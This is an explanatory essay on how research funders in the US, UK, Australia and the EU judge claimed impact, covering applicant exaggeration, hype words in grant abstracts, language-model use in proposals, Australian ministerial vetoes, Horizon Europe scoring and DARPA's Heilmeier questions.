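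### Researchers who defended the statements

Some of the academics Chubb interviewed supported the requirement. Researchers in health, engineering and environmental science often said they had always wanted their work to be useful. Some supporters thought being asked about impact helped academics clarify what their work was for. A British archaeologist called the requirement "a minor tax" on people with the privilege of working on whatever they liked. He thought it reasonable to make them consider who else might benefit and take steps to make that happen.

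This is some evidence that the statements made researchers think about users, but it comes from the researchers' own accounts. Much of the support also came from people in applied fields, who would probably have thought about users anyway. That makes the archaeologist a more interesting case, but Chubb doesn't report whether he did anything differently. *Academics fear the value of knowledge for its own sake is diminishing*, in The Conversation, says that others in the wider debate have welcomed impact because it gives academics a chance to make their work more visible. Attitudes may also have softened since 2011. Reed and Chubb (2018) describe growing acceptance of impact as universities invested in support for it, though Reed ran a company that trained researchers in impact, which gave him a reason to notice enthusiasm for it.

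Another defence is that an impact statement describes hopes, not forecasts. The UK research councils asked only for potential impact. Chubb thinks many interviewees misread the policy when they complained about having to predict the future, although some of them replied that asking who will benefit, and how, amounts to asking for a prediction. *Rethinking The Language Of Research* supports the complaint, arguing that funders have borrowed their planning methods from government and charity programmes, which, unlike research, are designed to produce a particular result.

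The defence works for a researcher who writes, and believes, that a study of brain cells might one day help people with dementia, but not for the chemist who said he would not believe the claim himself. Many cases fall in between, because "might" can mean a chance of one in three or one in ten thousand. An applicant who expects one in ten thousand, but knows that reviewers will imagine something closer to one in three, misleads them without writing anything false. Stating the probability would solve this problem but would probably lower the applicant's score.

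Even if applicants sincerely hope for the impact they describe, reviewers can't use those hopes to choose between projects unless applicants with better projects express larger ones, which is unlikely.

### Why unchecked claims grow

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that people can send without effort or expense and that nobody can hold them to. Most claims about future impact are cheap talk in this sense. A sentence about curing dementia takes no longer to write than one about helping a local clinic, and the funder rarely checks later what happened.

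Suppose reviewers score projects for impact and subtract 3 points from every claim because they have learned that applicants typically exaggerate by that much. An honest applicant whose project is worth 5 claims 5, and reviewers score it 2. Another applicant, whose project is worth 2, claims 8, so reviewers score it 5 and rank the worse project higher.

| | True worth | Claim | Reviewers' reading |
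|---|---|---|---|
| No check, honest applicant | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| No check, exaggerating applicant | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Effective check, better project | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Effective check, worse project | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The honest applicant can fix this by claiming 8, which reviewers would correctly read as 5. So even applicants who don't want to mislead anyone have a reason to exaggerate. But then both applicants claim 8, and reviewers can't tell them apart. If the two kinds of project are equally common, the best estimate for a claim of 8 is 3.5, so reviewers should subtract 4.5 instead of 3. Applicants then have a reason to claim even more. In the extreme case, everyone claims the maximum, and reviewers would do just as well ignoring the statements.

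Real applicants don't all go that far, since some dislike lying and others worry about looking ridiculous to reviewers who know the field. This limits the exaggeration, but honest applicants still lose points to those who exaggerate more. The model also fits Roberts's finding that NSF grantees who claimed a social benefit were no more likely than others to plan to reach users.

A check can change the incentive. Suppose the funder later checks a share p of its grantees, and deducts k points from a grantee's next application for every point of exaggeration. The grantee keeps the original gain, because the grant has already been spent. Exaggerating by e points then brings an expected gain of:

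e − pke = e(1 − pk)

This is negative whenever pk is greater than 1. If the funder checks one grantee in four and deducts 5 points for each point of exaggeration, an applicant who exaggerates by 6 gains 6 points now and expects to lose 0.25 × 30, or 7.5, later. Applicants then do better by being honest, so reviewers can stop subtracting 3 and the better project wins. A funder that checks only one grantee in twenty would have to deduct more than 20 points per point of exaggeration to get the same result.

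The calculation assumes that grantees care about their next application as much as this one, and that the checker can tell what the project was worth when they applied. The second assumption is a serious problem for research. A project might have a one-in-ten chance of producing a benefit worth 50 points and otherwise produce none. An honest applicant would claim the average, 5 points. Nine times in ten, a checker would find no benefit and treat the whole claim as exaggeration. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.25 × 25, or about 5.6 points, which is more than the applicant gained from the claim. A funder that penalized disappointing results would therefore drive away honest applicants with ambitious projects.

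Checking what the applicant knew or controlled would be fairer. A funder can find out whether the hospital named in a proposal had agreed to test the device, whether the figure for the number of patients has a source, and whether the promised workshop took place. Since 2013 the NSF has gone some way towards this by requiring returning applicants to describe the broader impacts of their earlier work, but applicants write those descriptions themselves. Funders can also give more credit to claims that someone has committed resources to, such as a company's own money. Universities also have reasons to present their past impact in a flattering way, but assessors can at least ask for evidence of it.

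### Promotional language in grant abstracts

The interviews and the model both suggest that applicants will oversell their work. One way to look for this on a large scale is to count the words they use. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, examined 901,717 abstracts of projects that the NIH and related agencies funded between 1985 and 2020. They compared how often each adjective appeared in the first and last years, and found 1,888 with a statistically significant change. Two of the researchers then read these adjectives in context and judged a word promotional if deleting it, or replacing it with a more neutral one, would lose no information, as with "novel" in "novel radiosensitizing agents".

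Of 139 adjectives classed as hype, 130 had become more common and 9 less common. "Novel", "critical" and "key" rose most in absolute terms, and "major" and "important" fell most. By 2020, "novel" appeared in 36% of abstracts. Adjectives as a whole were no more frequent than in 1985, so applicants had changed which ones they used. The net increase in hype adjectives was about 7,000 per million words, or nearly three more in an abstract of average length (just under 400 words).

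Millar and colleagues also report that the share of abstracts with at least one of the 139 words rose from 72% to 97%. This figure is less informative than it looks, since they chose the words partly because their frequency had changed, mostly upwards. The share would also rise if abstracts got longer.

Impact requirements can't be blamed for the whole trend. The study's data begin 12 years before the NSF adopted Broader Impacts, and they come from a different agency, the NIH. The NIH tells reviewers to consider a project's significance and innovation as well as its overall impact, and applicants may echo those words. The largest increase was in words about novelty, which usually promote the science rather than its usefulness to outsiders. Millar and colleagues point to other possible causes, including tougher competition, more emotional language in the news media and ordinary changes in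 English. Strong words weaken with use, so "critical" may now mean little more than "important" once did. Some research has also grown in scale, so "massive" is sometimes accurate.

Scientists have also come to use more promotional language where nobody asks for an impact statement. In a follow-up study reported by Medical Xpress (2023), Millar and colleagues found that nearly all the hype terms had also become much more common in journal abstracts reporting NIH-funded research. The trends closely followed those in the funding applications. Habits learned in grant writing may carry over into papers, as the article suggests, but the same pressures could also affect both.

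A promotional word can be accurate, as when a proposal describes a method as "novel" and nobody has used it before. Counting such words can't show whether they are accurate. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, 2024) discusses evidence that promotional language may help convey a proposal's originality to reviewers.

Exaggeration may also help applicants win grants. Millar and colleagues studied only successful applications, so they couldn't test this. Kellogg Insight's *A Little Hype Can Help Scientists Win Grants* describes a study of 16,730 funded and rejected applications to the NIH, the NSF and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder. Using Millar's 139 words, the study linked promotional language to success. Researchers with better ideas may describe them more confidently, so this doesn't prove that adding "revolutionary" to a weak proposal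 would help, though the finding may well encourage applicants to try.

### Proposals written with language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made persuasive text much easier to produce. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of these models in about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH proposals from two large American universities, with start dates from 2021 to 2025. Unlike most studies of grants, it included rejected proposals. It also examined the public abstracts of about 57,000 NSF and 74,000 NIH awards.

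To estimate how much of an abstract a language model had written or revised, researchers had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT. They compared the word frequencies in the two versions and looked for the same differences in later abstracts. Signs of language model use rose sharply from 2023 in both proposals and awards at both agencies studied. Individual abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of a model and another in which a model had apparently modified around 10–15% of the sentences. The method estimates changes in wording, so it would miss a researcher who used a chatbot to think of an impact and then wrote the sentence unaided.

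Qian and colleagues found that abstracts with more signs of language model use were closer in content to what the same agency had funded the year before. They ranked abstracts by how much they differed from those earlier awards. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of model use corresponded to a drop of about 5 percentile points in this ranking for NSF awards and 4 for NIH awards. The comparison was between projects by the same researcher, so the drop isn't merely due to conventional scientists using language models more.

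Qian and colleagues checked whether language models were just making everyone sound alike. They measured 2021 abstracts that a model had rewritten and found them almost exactly as distinctive as the originals, which suggests that the projects themselves were more conventional. The models may not have caused this, because researchers may turn to a chatbot when they have a safe, routine project to write up. Qian and colleagues therefore describe their results as correlations.

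At the NIH, the same difference in use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. The study found no significant association at the NSF, but it included so few NSF proposals that it could have missed a modest one. It analysed whole abstracts, so it is unclear whether researchers used the models more for claims about impact than for the science.

There is reason to expect applicants to use chatbots for impact statements, since many scientists find that section the most tedious to write. Before language models, a detailed plan was at least evidence that somebody had spent time on it. A chatbot can now produce a plausible audience, timetable and evaluation plan in seconds, and these are among the features that the ARIS rubric rewards. Reviewers who give credit for them may increasingly be rewarding applicants for using a chatbot.

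Of the two American agencies, the NIH responded more strictly. The NSF has encouraged applicants to disclose their use of generative AI and holds them responsible for accuracy and originality, according to Qian and colleagues. Under *Apply Responsibly* (2025), the NIH refuses applications substantially developed by AI, or containing sections that were, from the receipt date of September 25, 2025. It also limits each principal investigator to six applications a year. The agency explained in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, that some investigators had submitted large numbers of applications, possibly with the help of AI. It also reported that, in a few cases, AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40.

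The limit gives applicants a reason to submit only their best ideas, though it directly affects only the relatively few who used to submit more than six applications. The ban is harder to enforce, because a researcher can edit a chatbot's draft until nobody can tell where it came from. *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, which the University of California, San Francisco wrote for its researchers, requires investigators to certify their applications before submission. It warns that fabricated citations and other misleading content could lead to a misconduct review or the loss of an award. That threat gives applicants a reason to check their references, but it is much harder to prove that an applicant exaggerated the hope of curing dementia than that they fabricated a citation.

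## Impact tests in Australian and European Union funding

NSF reviewers often ignored the impact statement, and UK applicants could usually rewrite a weak one. In Australia and the European Union, a poor judgment on impact could lead more directly to rejection. Australian education ministers refused to fund some projects that experts had recommended, because the ministers thought the research was a waste of public money. In most EU collaborative research, impact counts for at least a third of the marks.

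### The National Interest Test

The Australian Research Council (ARC) is the main funder of non-medical research in Australia. Until July 2024, its chief executive recommended projects and the education minister made the final decision. In 2018, the ARC began requiring a National Interest Test statement, a short account of how a project would benefit Australia.

The original statement could be up to 150 words long, according to the Australian Research Council's guide for applicants, *National Interest Test statement*. It had to describe the project, the gap it would fill, its benefit to Australia and how the results might come to be used. The agency's chief executive, helped by its academic directors, had to be satisfied with the statement before the application went to the minister. Peer reviewers assessed national benefit separately, so applicants had to make much the same case to both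 groups. The minister could disagree with both assessments.

The chief executive could also send statements back. Research Professional News' *Tighter rules and increased rewrite requests* describes research managers' concern after the ARC repeatedly asked universities for rewrites. The agency was also proposing to cut the number of chances to fix a statement, eventually to zero, at which point a project with excellent reviews might have failed because of one paragraph.

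The Australian Research Council (ARC) simplified its National Interest Test in December 2022. Applicants now have up to 200 words to say what gap the project addresses, how it could benefit Australians and how they might promote the results outside academia. A deputy vice-chancellor at the university certifies that the statement answers these questions in plain English, and the ARC accepts the certified statement as final. The ARC's *Simpler National Interest Test (NIT) statement will help researchers* (2022) announced that peer reviewers would also use the statement when considering a project's benefit.

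This meant that people who read the whole application judged the substance. But the university that certifies the statement also wants the grant, so it has little reason to challenge the kind of embellishment that Chubb's Australian interviewees admitted to.

The test is also easier to pass than its name suggests. A statement can't present new knowledge as the only main outcome, but the guide allows applicants in fundamental research to mention international collaboration, guidance for future research or the training of new researchers. It also reminds them that they can say outcomes "might" happen. Australian mathematicians can therefore list much the same benefits as their American counterparts.

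### Grants that ministers refused

Ministers refused recommended grants both before and after the test existed.

| Education minister | When | Grants refused | Reported grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brendan Nelson | 2004 and 2005 | 10 | Poor value for money |
| Simon Birmingham | 2017 and 2018 | 11 | Poor value for money |
| Dan Tehan | December 2020 | 5 | National security |
| Stuart Robert (acting) | December 2021 | 6 | Value for money and national interest |
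| Jason Clare | May 2026 | 13 | Security, defence or international relations |

Most of the dates and grounds come from *Trusting Australia's Ability* (Sheil, Dodds and Hutchinson, 2023), the report of an independent review of the ARC. *Labor minister vetos research grants on national security grounds* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the 27 projects Nelson, Birmingham and Robert turned down were all in the humanities and social sciences.

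The 11 grants Birmingham refused were worth A$4.2 million, The Conversation reported. He kept the refusals secret even from the researchers, although an earlier government had set a protocol that ministers should declare them. Times Higher Education's *Australian ministers claim public support for vetoing research* quotes his successor, Tehan, defending the decision by citing an A$220,000 project on "post-Orientalist arts of the Strait of Gibraltar".

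But Tehan's own government later funded four of the 11. Powell, in *Education minister reverses research veto*, reports that one was a fellowship of A$802,750 for a specialist in music and birdsong. The researchers may have improved their applications, but the national benefit of their projects probably didn't change so much within a year or two. The reversals suggest that whether a project was funded depended partly on who was minister.

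The refusals became public in 2018, the year the ARC introduced the test. If the test was meant to reassure ministers that the projects were worthwhile, it did not stop Robert from rejecting some of them. Research Professional News' *Australian researchers write to minister about vetoed grants* reports that he approved only 587 of the 593 Discovery Projects the ARC had recommended, a decision that emerged on December 24, 2021. Discovery Projects is the agency's main scheme for fundamental research. All six rejected projects were in the humanities. Brookes' *Minister rejects six peer-reviewed ARC research grants on 'national interest' grounds* reports that two concerned China and two concerned climate.

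The ARC's chief executive had already judged all six to be in the national interest. Times Higher Education's *Australian minister 'briefed three times' on vetoed research* (2022) also reports that there were no criteria for judging a project poor value for money. A researcher could therefore satisfy both the peer reviewers and the national interest test and still lose the grant under an unwritten standard.

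Robert refused only six of the 593 recommended projects, about 1%, but it was probably not by chance that all six were in the humanities. Even if half of the recommended projects had been in the humanities, a random pick of six would have produced that result less than 2% of the time. Applicants in chemistry probably had little to fear, but those who studied Chinese literature had a reason to change their title or topic. The number of refusals doesn't show how many did.

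The refusals also angered researchers whose projects were never at risk. Sixty-three holders of the ARC's senior fellowships asked the government to accept all the agency's funding recommendations, and some members of its College of Experts, which assesses applications, resigned. Sheil and colleagues warned that such interventions endangered peer review, which is largely voluntary. Applicants, whose success rate was already about 20%, had another reason to think their effort might be wasted.

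One argument for letting ministers refuse grants is that ministers, unlike peer reviewers, answer to voters for public money. In March 2022 a Senate committee considered a bill to remove the power. The committee argued that making the minister "rubber-stamp" the agency's choices would override the principle of responsible government, according to Research Professional News' *Senate inquiry says veto should stay but recommends independent review*.

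This is a good argument for letting ministers set budgets, priorities and rules, but a weaker one for letting them overrule experts on single projects, which ministers know much less about. It doesn't support secret refusals, since ministers can't answer to voters for decisions that voters don't know about.

### The reforms after 2023

Sheil and colleagues recommended that an independent board approve individual grants and that the minister intervene only over a potential threat to national security. The minister would still oversee the program's rules and funding. They argued that the board would be better placed than the minister or the chief executive to judge claims about the national interest.

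In August 2023, the government agreed, at least in principle, to all ten of the review's recommendations, according to the Department of Education's *Review of the Australian Research Council Act 2001*. Parliament passed the law in March 2024. Lab Online's *Australian Research Council Amendment Bill passes into law* (2024) described it as abolishing the ministerial veto, but the minister kept the right to approve grants of nationally significant scale and to block others for reasons of security, defence or international relations.

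Clare, who had introduced the law, used this power against 13 projects in May 2026, more than any earlier minister had refused in the cases listed above. The Australian Research Council's *Update on Research Security* (2026) gives the number of projects in each scheme but no details of them, "for national interest reasons". Security is a narrower ground than value for money, and the minister must inform a parliamentary committee on intelligence, but outsiders can't check whether he applied it narrowly.

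Some of the discretion has also moved to an earlier stage. Times Higher Education reports that the ARC now screens proposals using at least 11 indicators of security risk, so that it can warn the minister in advance, and that the extra checks have brought back long delays. Any project the agency drops during this screening won't appear in the count of ministerial refusals. In March 2026 Clare also told the agency, which now approves the grants, that he expected it to back research that supports an "inclusive national identity", though this guidance is much weaker than a veto.

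Under the Australian Research Council's *Discovery Program Grant Guidelines (2024 edition)* (2024), peer reviewers do most of the assessment of impact. Applicants submit a short expression of interest, and those shortlisted write a full application. Reviewers weight the full application 45% on the project's quality and innovation, 30% on the researchers, 15% on benefit and 10% on feasibility. Benefit includes new knowledge as well as economic, social and other benefits for Australia. The board then makes its decision, also considering the government's priorities. The Australian Research Council's *Explanatory Statement* (2025) describes later amendments to these guidelines, none of which changed the substance of the criteria.

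Full applications still need a National Interest Test statement. The Australian Research Council publishes the statements of funded projects from 2019 onwards in *National Interest Test Statements*. Researchers could use them to measure boilerplate, because each is a complete answer to the funder's question. The statements of rejected applicants would be missing, however.

The test may soon change. The Australian Research Council's *National Competitive Grants Program Policy Review Final Report* (2026), published in July, lists the test among the requirements that the agency will reconsider as it replaces 15 grant schemes with seven. The agency will also consider taking advice from non-academic experts on societal impact and the national interest. It expects to open the first new scheme in March 2027, according to its *Revitalised NCGP*.

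### Australia's one assessment of past impact

In 2018 the ARC also tried judging impact after research was finished. Its Engagement and Impact assessment drew on the UK's REF. Universities submitted evidence for each broad field of research, and assessors gave the field separate ratings of high, medium or low for engagement with people outside academia, impact, and the university's approach to achieving impact. The ratings did not determine any funding.

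Sheil and colleagues thought the assessment had helped to make research more relevant, but they had doubts about its rigour. They feared that case studies favoured good writing and certain kinds of result, especially if the government ever tied funding to them. They also thought the assessment allowed too little time between research and use. In one example from their report, a type of solar cell that Martin Green invented in Australia in 1983 accounted for 91% of the silicon solar modules produced worldwide in 2021.

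Cost was another problem. The ARC ran a parallel assessment of research quality, Excellence in Research for Australia, and the University of Sydney said each round took more than 40,000 hours of staff time and over A$2 million in salaries. Sheil and colleagues concluded that the resources spent on both exercises would be better used to guide the design of grant programs. The ARC never held a second round of Engagement and Impact, so nobody can use it to see whether Australian universities improved.

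### How Horizon Europe scores impact

Horizon Europe is the EU's research program for 2021–2027. Much of its money goes to groups of universities, companies and public bodies from several countries. The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes topics along with the outcomes it expects, and applicants propose projects to achieve those outcomes.

Under the general annexes to the program's work programme, independent experts give each proposal up to five points each for excellence, impact, and the quality and efficiency of its implementation. A proposal normally needs at least 3 on each criterion and 10 in total, though some calls set other thresholds. Under the normal thresholds, a proposal that scores 5 for excellence, 5 for implementation and 2.5 for impact fails despite its total of 12.5.

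The experts judge impact by whether the project has a credible route to the outcomes in the call, how large and significant its contribution is likely to be, and how good the plans are for spreading and using the results. Applicants have less latitude than at the NSF because the impact must match the outcomes in the call. For example, a summer workshop for schoolchildren would do little for a proposal on a topic that asks for cheaper batteries.

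Impact matters even more in innovation actions, which pay for work closer to the market, such as prototypes and demonstrations. To rank these proposals, the Commission multiplies the impact score by 1.5. Suppose it has money for one of two proposals:

| | Excellence | Impact | Implementation | Plain total | Total with impact × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 5 | 3.5 | 4 | 12.5 | 14.25 |
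| Proposal B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 14.5 |

In an ordinary research action, A would win by half a point. In an innovation action, B would win by a quarter of a point, even though its science is weaker and its plan for carrying out the project barely meets the threshold. If the experts had given B 4.5 for impact instead of 5, its weighted total would have been 13.75 and A would have won.

If the three scores vary equally and independently, the multiplier raises impact's share of the variance in the total score from a third to 2.25 / (2.25 + 1 + 1), or 53%.

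Many good proposals meet the thresholds but rank too low to be funded, so small differences in score can decide where a lot of money goes. The Commission's 2024 evaluation of Horizon 2020, the previous program, estimated that the program would have needed another €159 billion to fund every high-quality proposal.

### The European Research Council

The European Research Council (ERC), part of the same EU program, does not score impact for its main research grants. It judges only scientific excellence, meaning the quality of the project and of the researcher. Applicants choose their own topics. A mathematician can apply without claiming a practical use, and reviewers don't have to guess whether a theorem will matter to industry in thirty years.

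The ERC would choose Proposal A because it has the better science. This would be a mistake if B's higher impact score correctly predicted a larger benefit, but the right choice if the score mostly reflected a confident forecast. Researchers could test this by following proposals to the same call that had similar marks for excellence but different marks for impact. Comparing the outcomes of ERC grants and innovation actions would not settle it, because they attract different people and support different kinds of work.

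In the Australian dispute, Sheil and colleagues cited the ERC as an example of a funder where experts assess proposals without political interference, under a governing council of distinguished researchers.

### Does the impact score reward help with writing?

Scoring impact sections creates demand for people who know how to write them. Large universities employ staff to help with EU applications, and consultants sell the same service. An extra half point for a better-written section can be enough to win funding, as in the example of A and B.

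*Who Benefits from Ex Ante Societal Impact Evaluation in the European Funding Arena?* (De Jong and Muhonen, 2020) compares countries' capacity for societal impact in the social sciences and humanities. If applicants from one country write stronger impact sections, they may have closer contacts with ministries, charities and companies. They may then deserve a higher score, since those contacts make it more likely that someone will use the results. But they may only have had better advice on what evaluators like to read, in which case the higher score would not reflect a better chance of the results being used.

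Comparing the impact and excellence scores of applicants with and without professional help could separate these explanations. Good advisers might improve both sections, but if they mainly teach people to write about impact, the impact score should rise more. A stricter test would be to give evaluators two versions of an impact section with the same partners and commitments, one of them edited by a specialist. If the edited version scored much higher, the difference could only come from the writing. Chatbots may already be reducing the advantage of applicants who can afford an adviser.

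The Commission's 2025 interim evaluation of Horizon Europe estimated that each euro of EU funding could add up to €11 to the economy by 2045. The Australian Research Council reports an estimated return of A$3.32 for every dollar it has spent on grants. Both estimates cover the funding as a whole, so they would be useful in deciding whether to spend more on research, but they do not show whether judging impact led either funder to choose better projects.

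### Who decides what counts as a benefit

The NSF mostly lets applicants choose which benefits to offer, and its reviewers have often paid little attention to what applicants write about them. Who defines a benefit, and when, matters much more when the judgment of impact has more influence on funding decisions. In Horizon Europe, officials define the benefits in the text of each call, before anyone applies. This gives officials considerable discretion, since a researcher whose idea fits no topic has nothing to apply for, but applicants can read the expected outcomes before deciding whether to spend months on a proposal.

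Australian ministers exercised their discretion at the end, when they could reject a project that had passed every published test, so applicants had no way to prepare for it. The resulting protests concerned about 1% of the projects in one round, which suggests that researchers objected more to how the decisions were made than to how many grants they lost. The EU's impact score affects the ranking of every proposal in a call, but applicants know the criteria and receive the evaluators' comments.

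When officials define benefits in advance, they must guess which outcomes will be useful several years later, and they may guess wrong for a whole field at once. Applicants also have a reason to reshape their projects to fit the call. The ERC limits these problems by giving researchers another place to take ideas that officials did not anticipate.

Both systems may soon give governments more influence over some of their research funding. In July 2025 the Commission proposed €175 billion for the EU's 2028–2034 research program. The proposal would keep the ERC but tie collaborative research more closely to a new European Competitiveness Fund, which could make industrial policy matter more in the choice of topics.

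Australia's education minister would approve grants under Prioritise, a new scheme for large projects on national priorities. The Australian Research Council (ARC) plans to award about three of these grants in each round, each worth A$4–6 million a year for up to seven years. The ARC gives the same legal status to a scheme for large collaborations, so the minister would presumably approve those grants too. That scheme would take nearly a fifth of the funding in the years when it runs.

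At least half of the Australian money would go to a scheme called Breakthrough, for excellent research in any field. Its projects must benefit Australia, but the ARC counts academic benefits.

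## The Heilmeier questions at DARPA and similar agencies

In Horizon Europe, officials set the goals and outside experts judge the proposals, whereas at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a program manager does both. The agency assesses proposed programs with a list of questions attributed to George Heilmeier, an engineer who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977.

### The eight questions

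DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* gives eight questions, which ask in substance:

1. What is the aim, in words free of jargon? People outside the field can then judge whether the aim is worth having.
2. How do people do this now, and where do current methods fall short? Without this baseline, nobody can tell how big an improvement would be.
3. What is new about the approach, and why should it work? The proposer needs a reason to expect success as well as a new idea.
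4. Who would care if it succeeded, and what would change? This is the impact question.
5. What are the risks? Grant applicants usually have reason to play these down.
6. How much will it cost? The agency can then compare the price with the benefit claimed under the fourth question.
7. How long will it take? A result may come too late to be useful.
8. What tests, midway and at the end, would show success? The proposer has to say in advance what would count as failure.

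The fourth question is only about what would happen if the project succeeded. An applicant with a one-in-ten chance of a large benefit can describe the benefit there and the low odds under risks, without having to combine them in one claim.

The list exists in several versions. Murray Wiki's *Heilmeier Catechism* has seven questions that Heilmeier "was purported to have asked". In 2019 DARPA described the questions as a way to help its officials think through proposed programs, so a program manager who wants to start one should be able to answer them too.

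### An example from car batteries

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, began funding research in 2009 and invited proposals for better electric car batteries a year later. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) gives enough detail to show how such a program could answer the Heilmeier questions. The risk and the two tests below are invented for illustration.

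| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Aim | A car battery that stores over 200 watt-hours per kilogram and 300 per litre, for at most $250 per kilowatt-hour |
| Present practice | Lithium-ion systems at $800–1,200 per kilowatt-hour |
| What is new | New anode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium |
| Who cares | Car buyers, and a country that wants lower oil imports and carbon emissions |
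| Risk | A new cell may wear out after a few hundred charges |
| Cost | $35 million for ten teams |
| Time | Two to three years per project, as is typical at ARPA-E |
| Tests | Midway, one cell meets the energy targets; at the end, a complete battery meets all the targets |

A 50-kilowatt-hour battery that passed both tests would cost $12,500, down from $40,000–60,000, and weigh less than 250 kilograms. An engineer can check whether a team has achieved this, which would be impossible if the team had promised only to "contribute to sustainable transport". But the tests cover only the battery, so a team could pass both and still be wrong in its answer to "Who cares?" if drivers disliked the cars or oil became very cheap.

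### How the setting differs from a grant competition

A grant panel usually compares projects that researchers thought up themselves, and has no further contact with the winners. At ARPA-E, a program director (the agency's name for a program manager) first designs a program around technical targets. The agency then invites short concept papers, which outside experts review. Some applicants then write full proposals, which other experts score. After the applicants reply to the reviewers' comments, the program director recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

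The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) counted 10,227 concept papers. Of these, 19% led to an invitation to submit a full proposal, so most applicants never had to write one. About 5% of applications passed both stages.

ARPA-E's program directors are technical experts on three-year terms, so they have little reason to make safe choices to protect a long career there. The National Academies note that the law that created the agency also requires them to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. Each team negotiates milestones with its program director and reports every quarter, when the agency can change or stop its funding.

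Paying quarterly and stopping after missed targets should reduce the incentive to exaggerate technical claims. Suppose an applicant has greatly overstated a project's chances. If the funder pays $2.4 million at the start, the applicant keeps all of it. If it pays $200,000 a quarter and stops after three quarters of missed targets, the applicant gets $600,000. Quarterly payments do much less to discourage exaggerated claims of public benefit, because a program director can't observe benefits such as lower oil imports at a progress meeting.

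### Choosing against the reviewers

DARPA's managers may ask for outside opinions but need not follow them. ARPA-E gives its program directors similar freedom but also collects reviewers' scores for every proposal, so researchers can see how often directors and reviewers disagree. Goldstein and Kearney examined 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015. For each program, they worked out which proposals would have won if ARPA-E had funded the same number in order of average score. Of 165 finished projects, 55% would not have been funded this way.

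The program directors paid some attention to the scores, since about 69% of selected projects would have fallen below the cut-off if they had ignored the scores. Each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of selection, compared with 47 percentage points under strict ranking.

ARPA-E's reviewers scored impact separately, usually for 30% of the total. The impact score predicted selection about as well as the score for scientific and technical merit, while the scores for qualifications and management predicted little or nothing. At the NSF, by contrast, most staff say they give Intellectual Merit more weight. However, ARPA-E's reviewers judged impact on the agency's energy mission, which is probably easier than judging benefit to society in general.

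Among proposals with the same average score, program directors tended to choose those on which reviewers disagreed. They favoured proposals that at least one reviewer had rated highly, and a low score from another reviewer did not seem to deter them. This should help unusual ideas that would lose out if a panel averaged its scores. The evidence that directors favoured high top scores is stronger than the evidence that they favoured disagreement itself, which no longer significantly predicted selection when Goldstein and Kearney excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews.

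Other scientists may share this preference. Shrader (2023) reports an experiment in which biomedical researchers also preferred to fund projects that divided reviewers. Agencies that average reviewers' scores may therefore be more cautious than the scientists who give them.

It is less clear whether the program directors chose well. Projects below the cut-off did about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest, such as private investment. But the study could have missed large differences. Projects with low average scores were an estimated 3 percentage points more likely to lead to a patent application, with a margin of error of about 23 points either way.

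Projects whose lowest score fell below the cut-off were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, which suggests that program directors may have been too quick to dismiss the critics. But this was one of 15 comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A more serious limitation is that Goldstein and Kearney could not observe what happened to the high-scoring proposals that program directors rejected.

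### Changing and stopping projects

ARPA-E rarely uses its power to stop a project early. The National Academies found 25 early terminations among 440 projects, or about 6%. They describe all 440 as completed but elsewhere count only 234 completed projects, which would make the share about 11%.

Program directors changed projects much more often than they ended them. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. On average, the agency extended projects by half a year and increased their budgets by $0.2 million. Program directors gave each project a quarterly rating: green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed major ones and might not recover. Of these ratings, 55% were green and 7% were red. All but three of the terminated projects had red as their last rating.

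A program director may delete a milestone because the team has learned that the target was misguided, or because the team was about to miss it. ARPA-E's records do not systematically include the reasons. So a green rating might mean that the team met a hard target, or that the program director replaced it with an easier one.

Seventy percent of projects changed program director at least once, so the director who accepted a team's original promises had often left before the project ended. The National Academies found no sign that these changes harmed projects, at least by the agency's own ratings. But a new director might find it harder to hold a team to promises made to someone else.

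*Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that ARPA-E's staff reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budget or timeline the staff cut were less likely to produce short-term outputs than other projects that ended up a similar size. The paper concludes that active management limits the losses on risky projects. This is plausible, but some cuts may also have damaged projects that would have recovered.

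All of this evidence comes from one agency's early years, and most of it comes from the same two researchers. They also analysed the data for the National Academies, so the 2017 assessment provides little independent confirmation of their papers.

### What the success stories leave out

None of these studies isolates the effect of the Heilmeier questions, and nobody appears to have published one that does. Program managers at DARPA and its imitators also have large budgets, short terms and the power to stop projects, any of which could explain their successes. An agency could test the questions by requiring written answers from a random half of its applicants, then comparing how the two groups' projects turn out.

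The internet and GPS, which supporters often cite to justify DARPA's budget, are the agency's most famous successes but particularly poor evidence that the Heilmeier questions work. Goldstein and Kearney date the agency's support for the research behind both to the 1950s and 1960s, before Heilmeier became director.

A better candidate is DARPA's later work on messenger RNA vaccines, the technology that Weissman and Karikó had struggled to fund. *A New Model for Philanthropy?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the vision of a program manager, Dan Wattendorf. But the questions may have mattered less than his judgment or budget. A fair test would also include the programs that failed. The same article reports that governments have had difficulty creating new agencies on DARPA's model, including one in the Department of Homeland Security.

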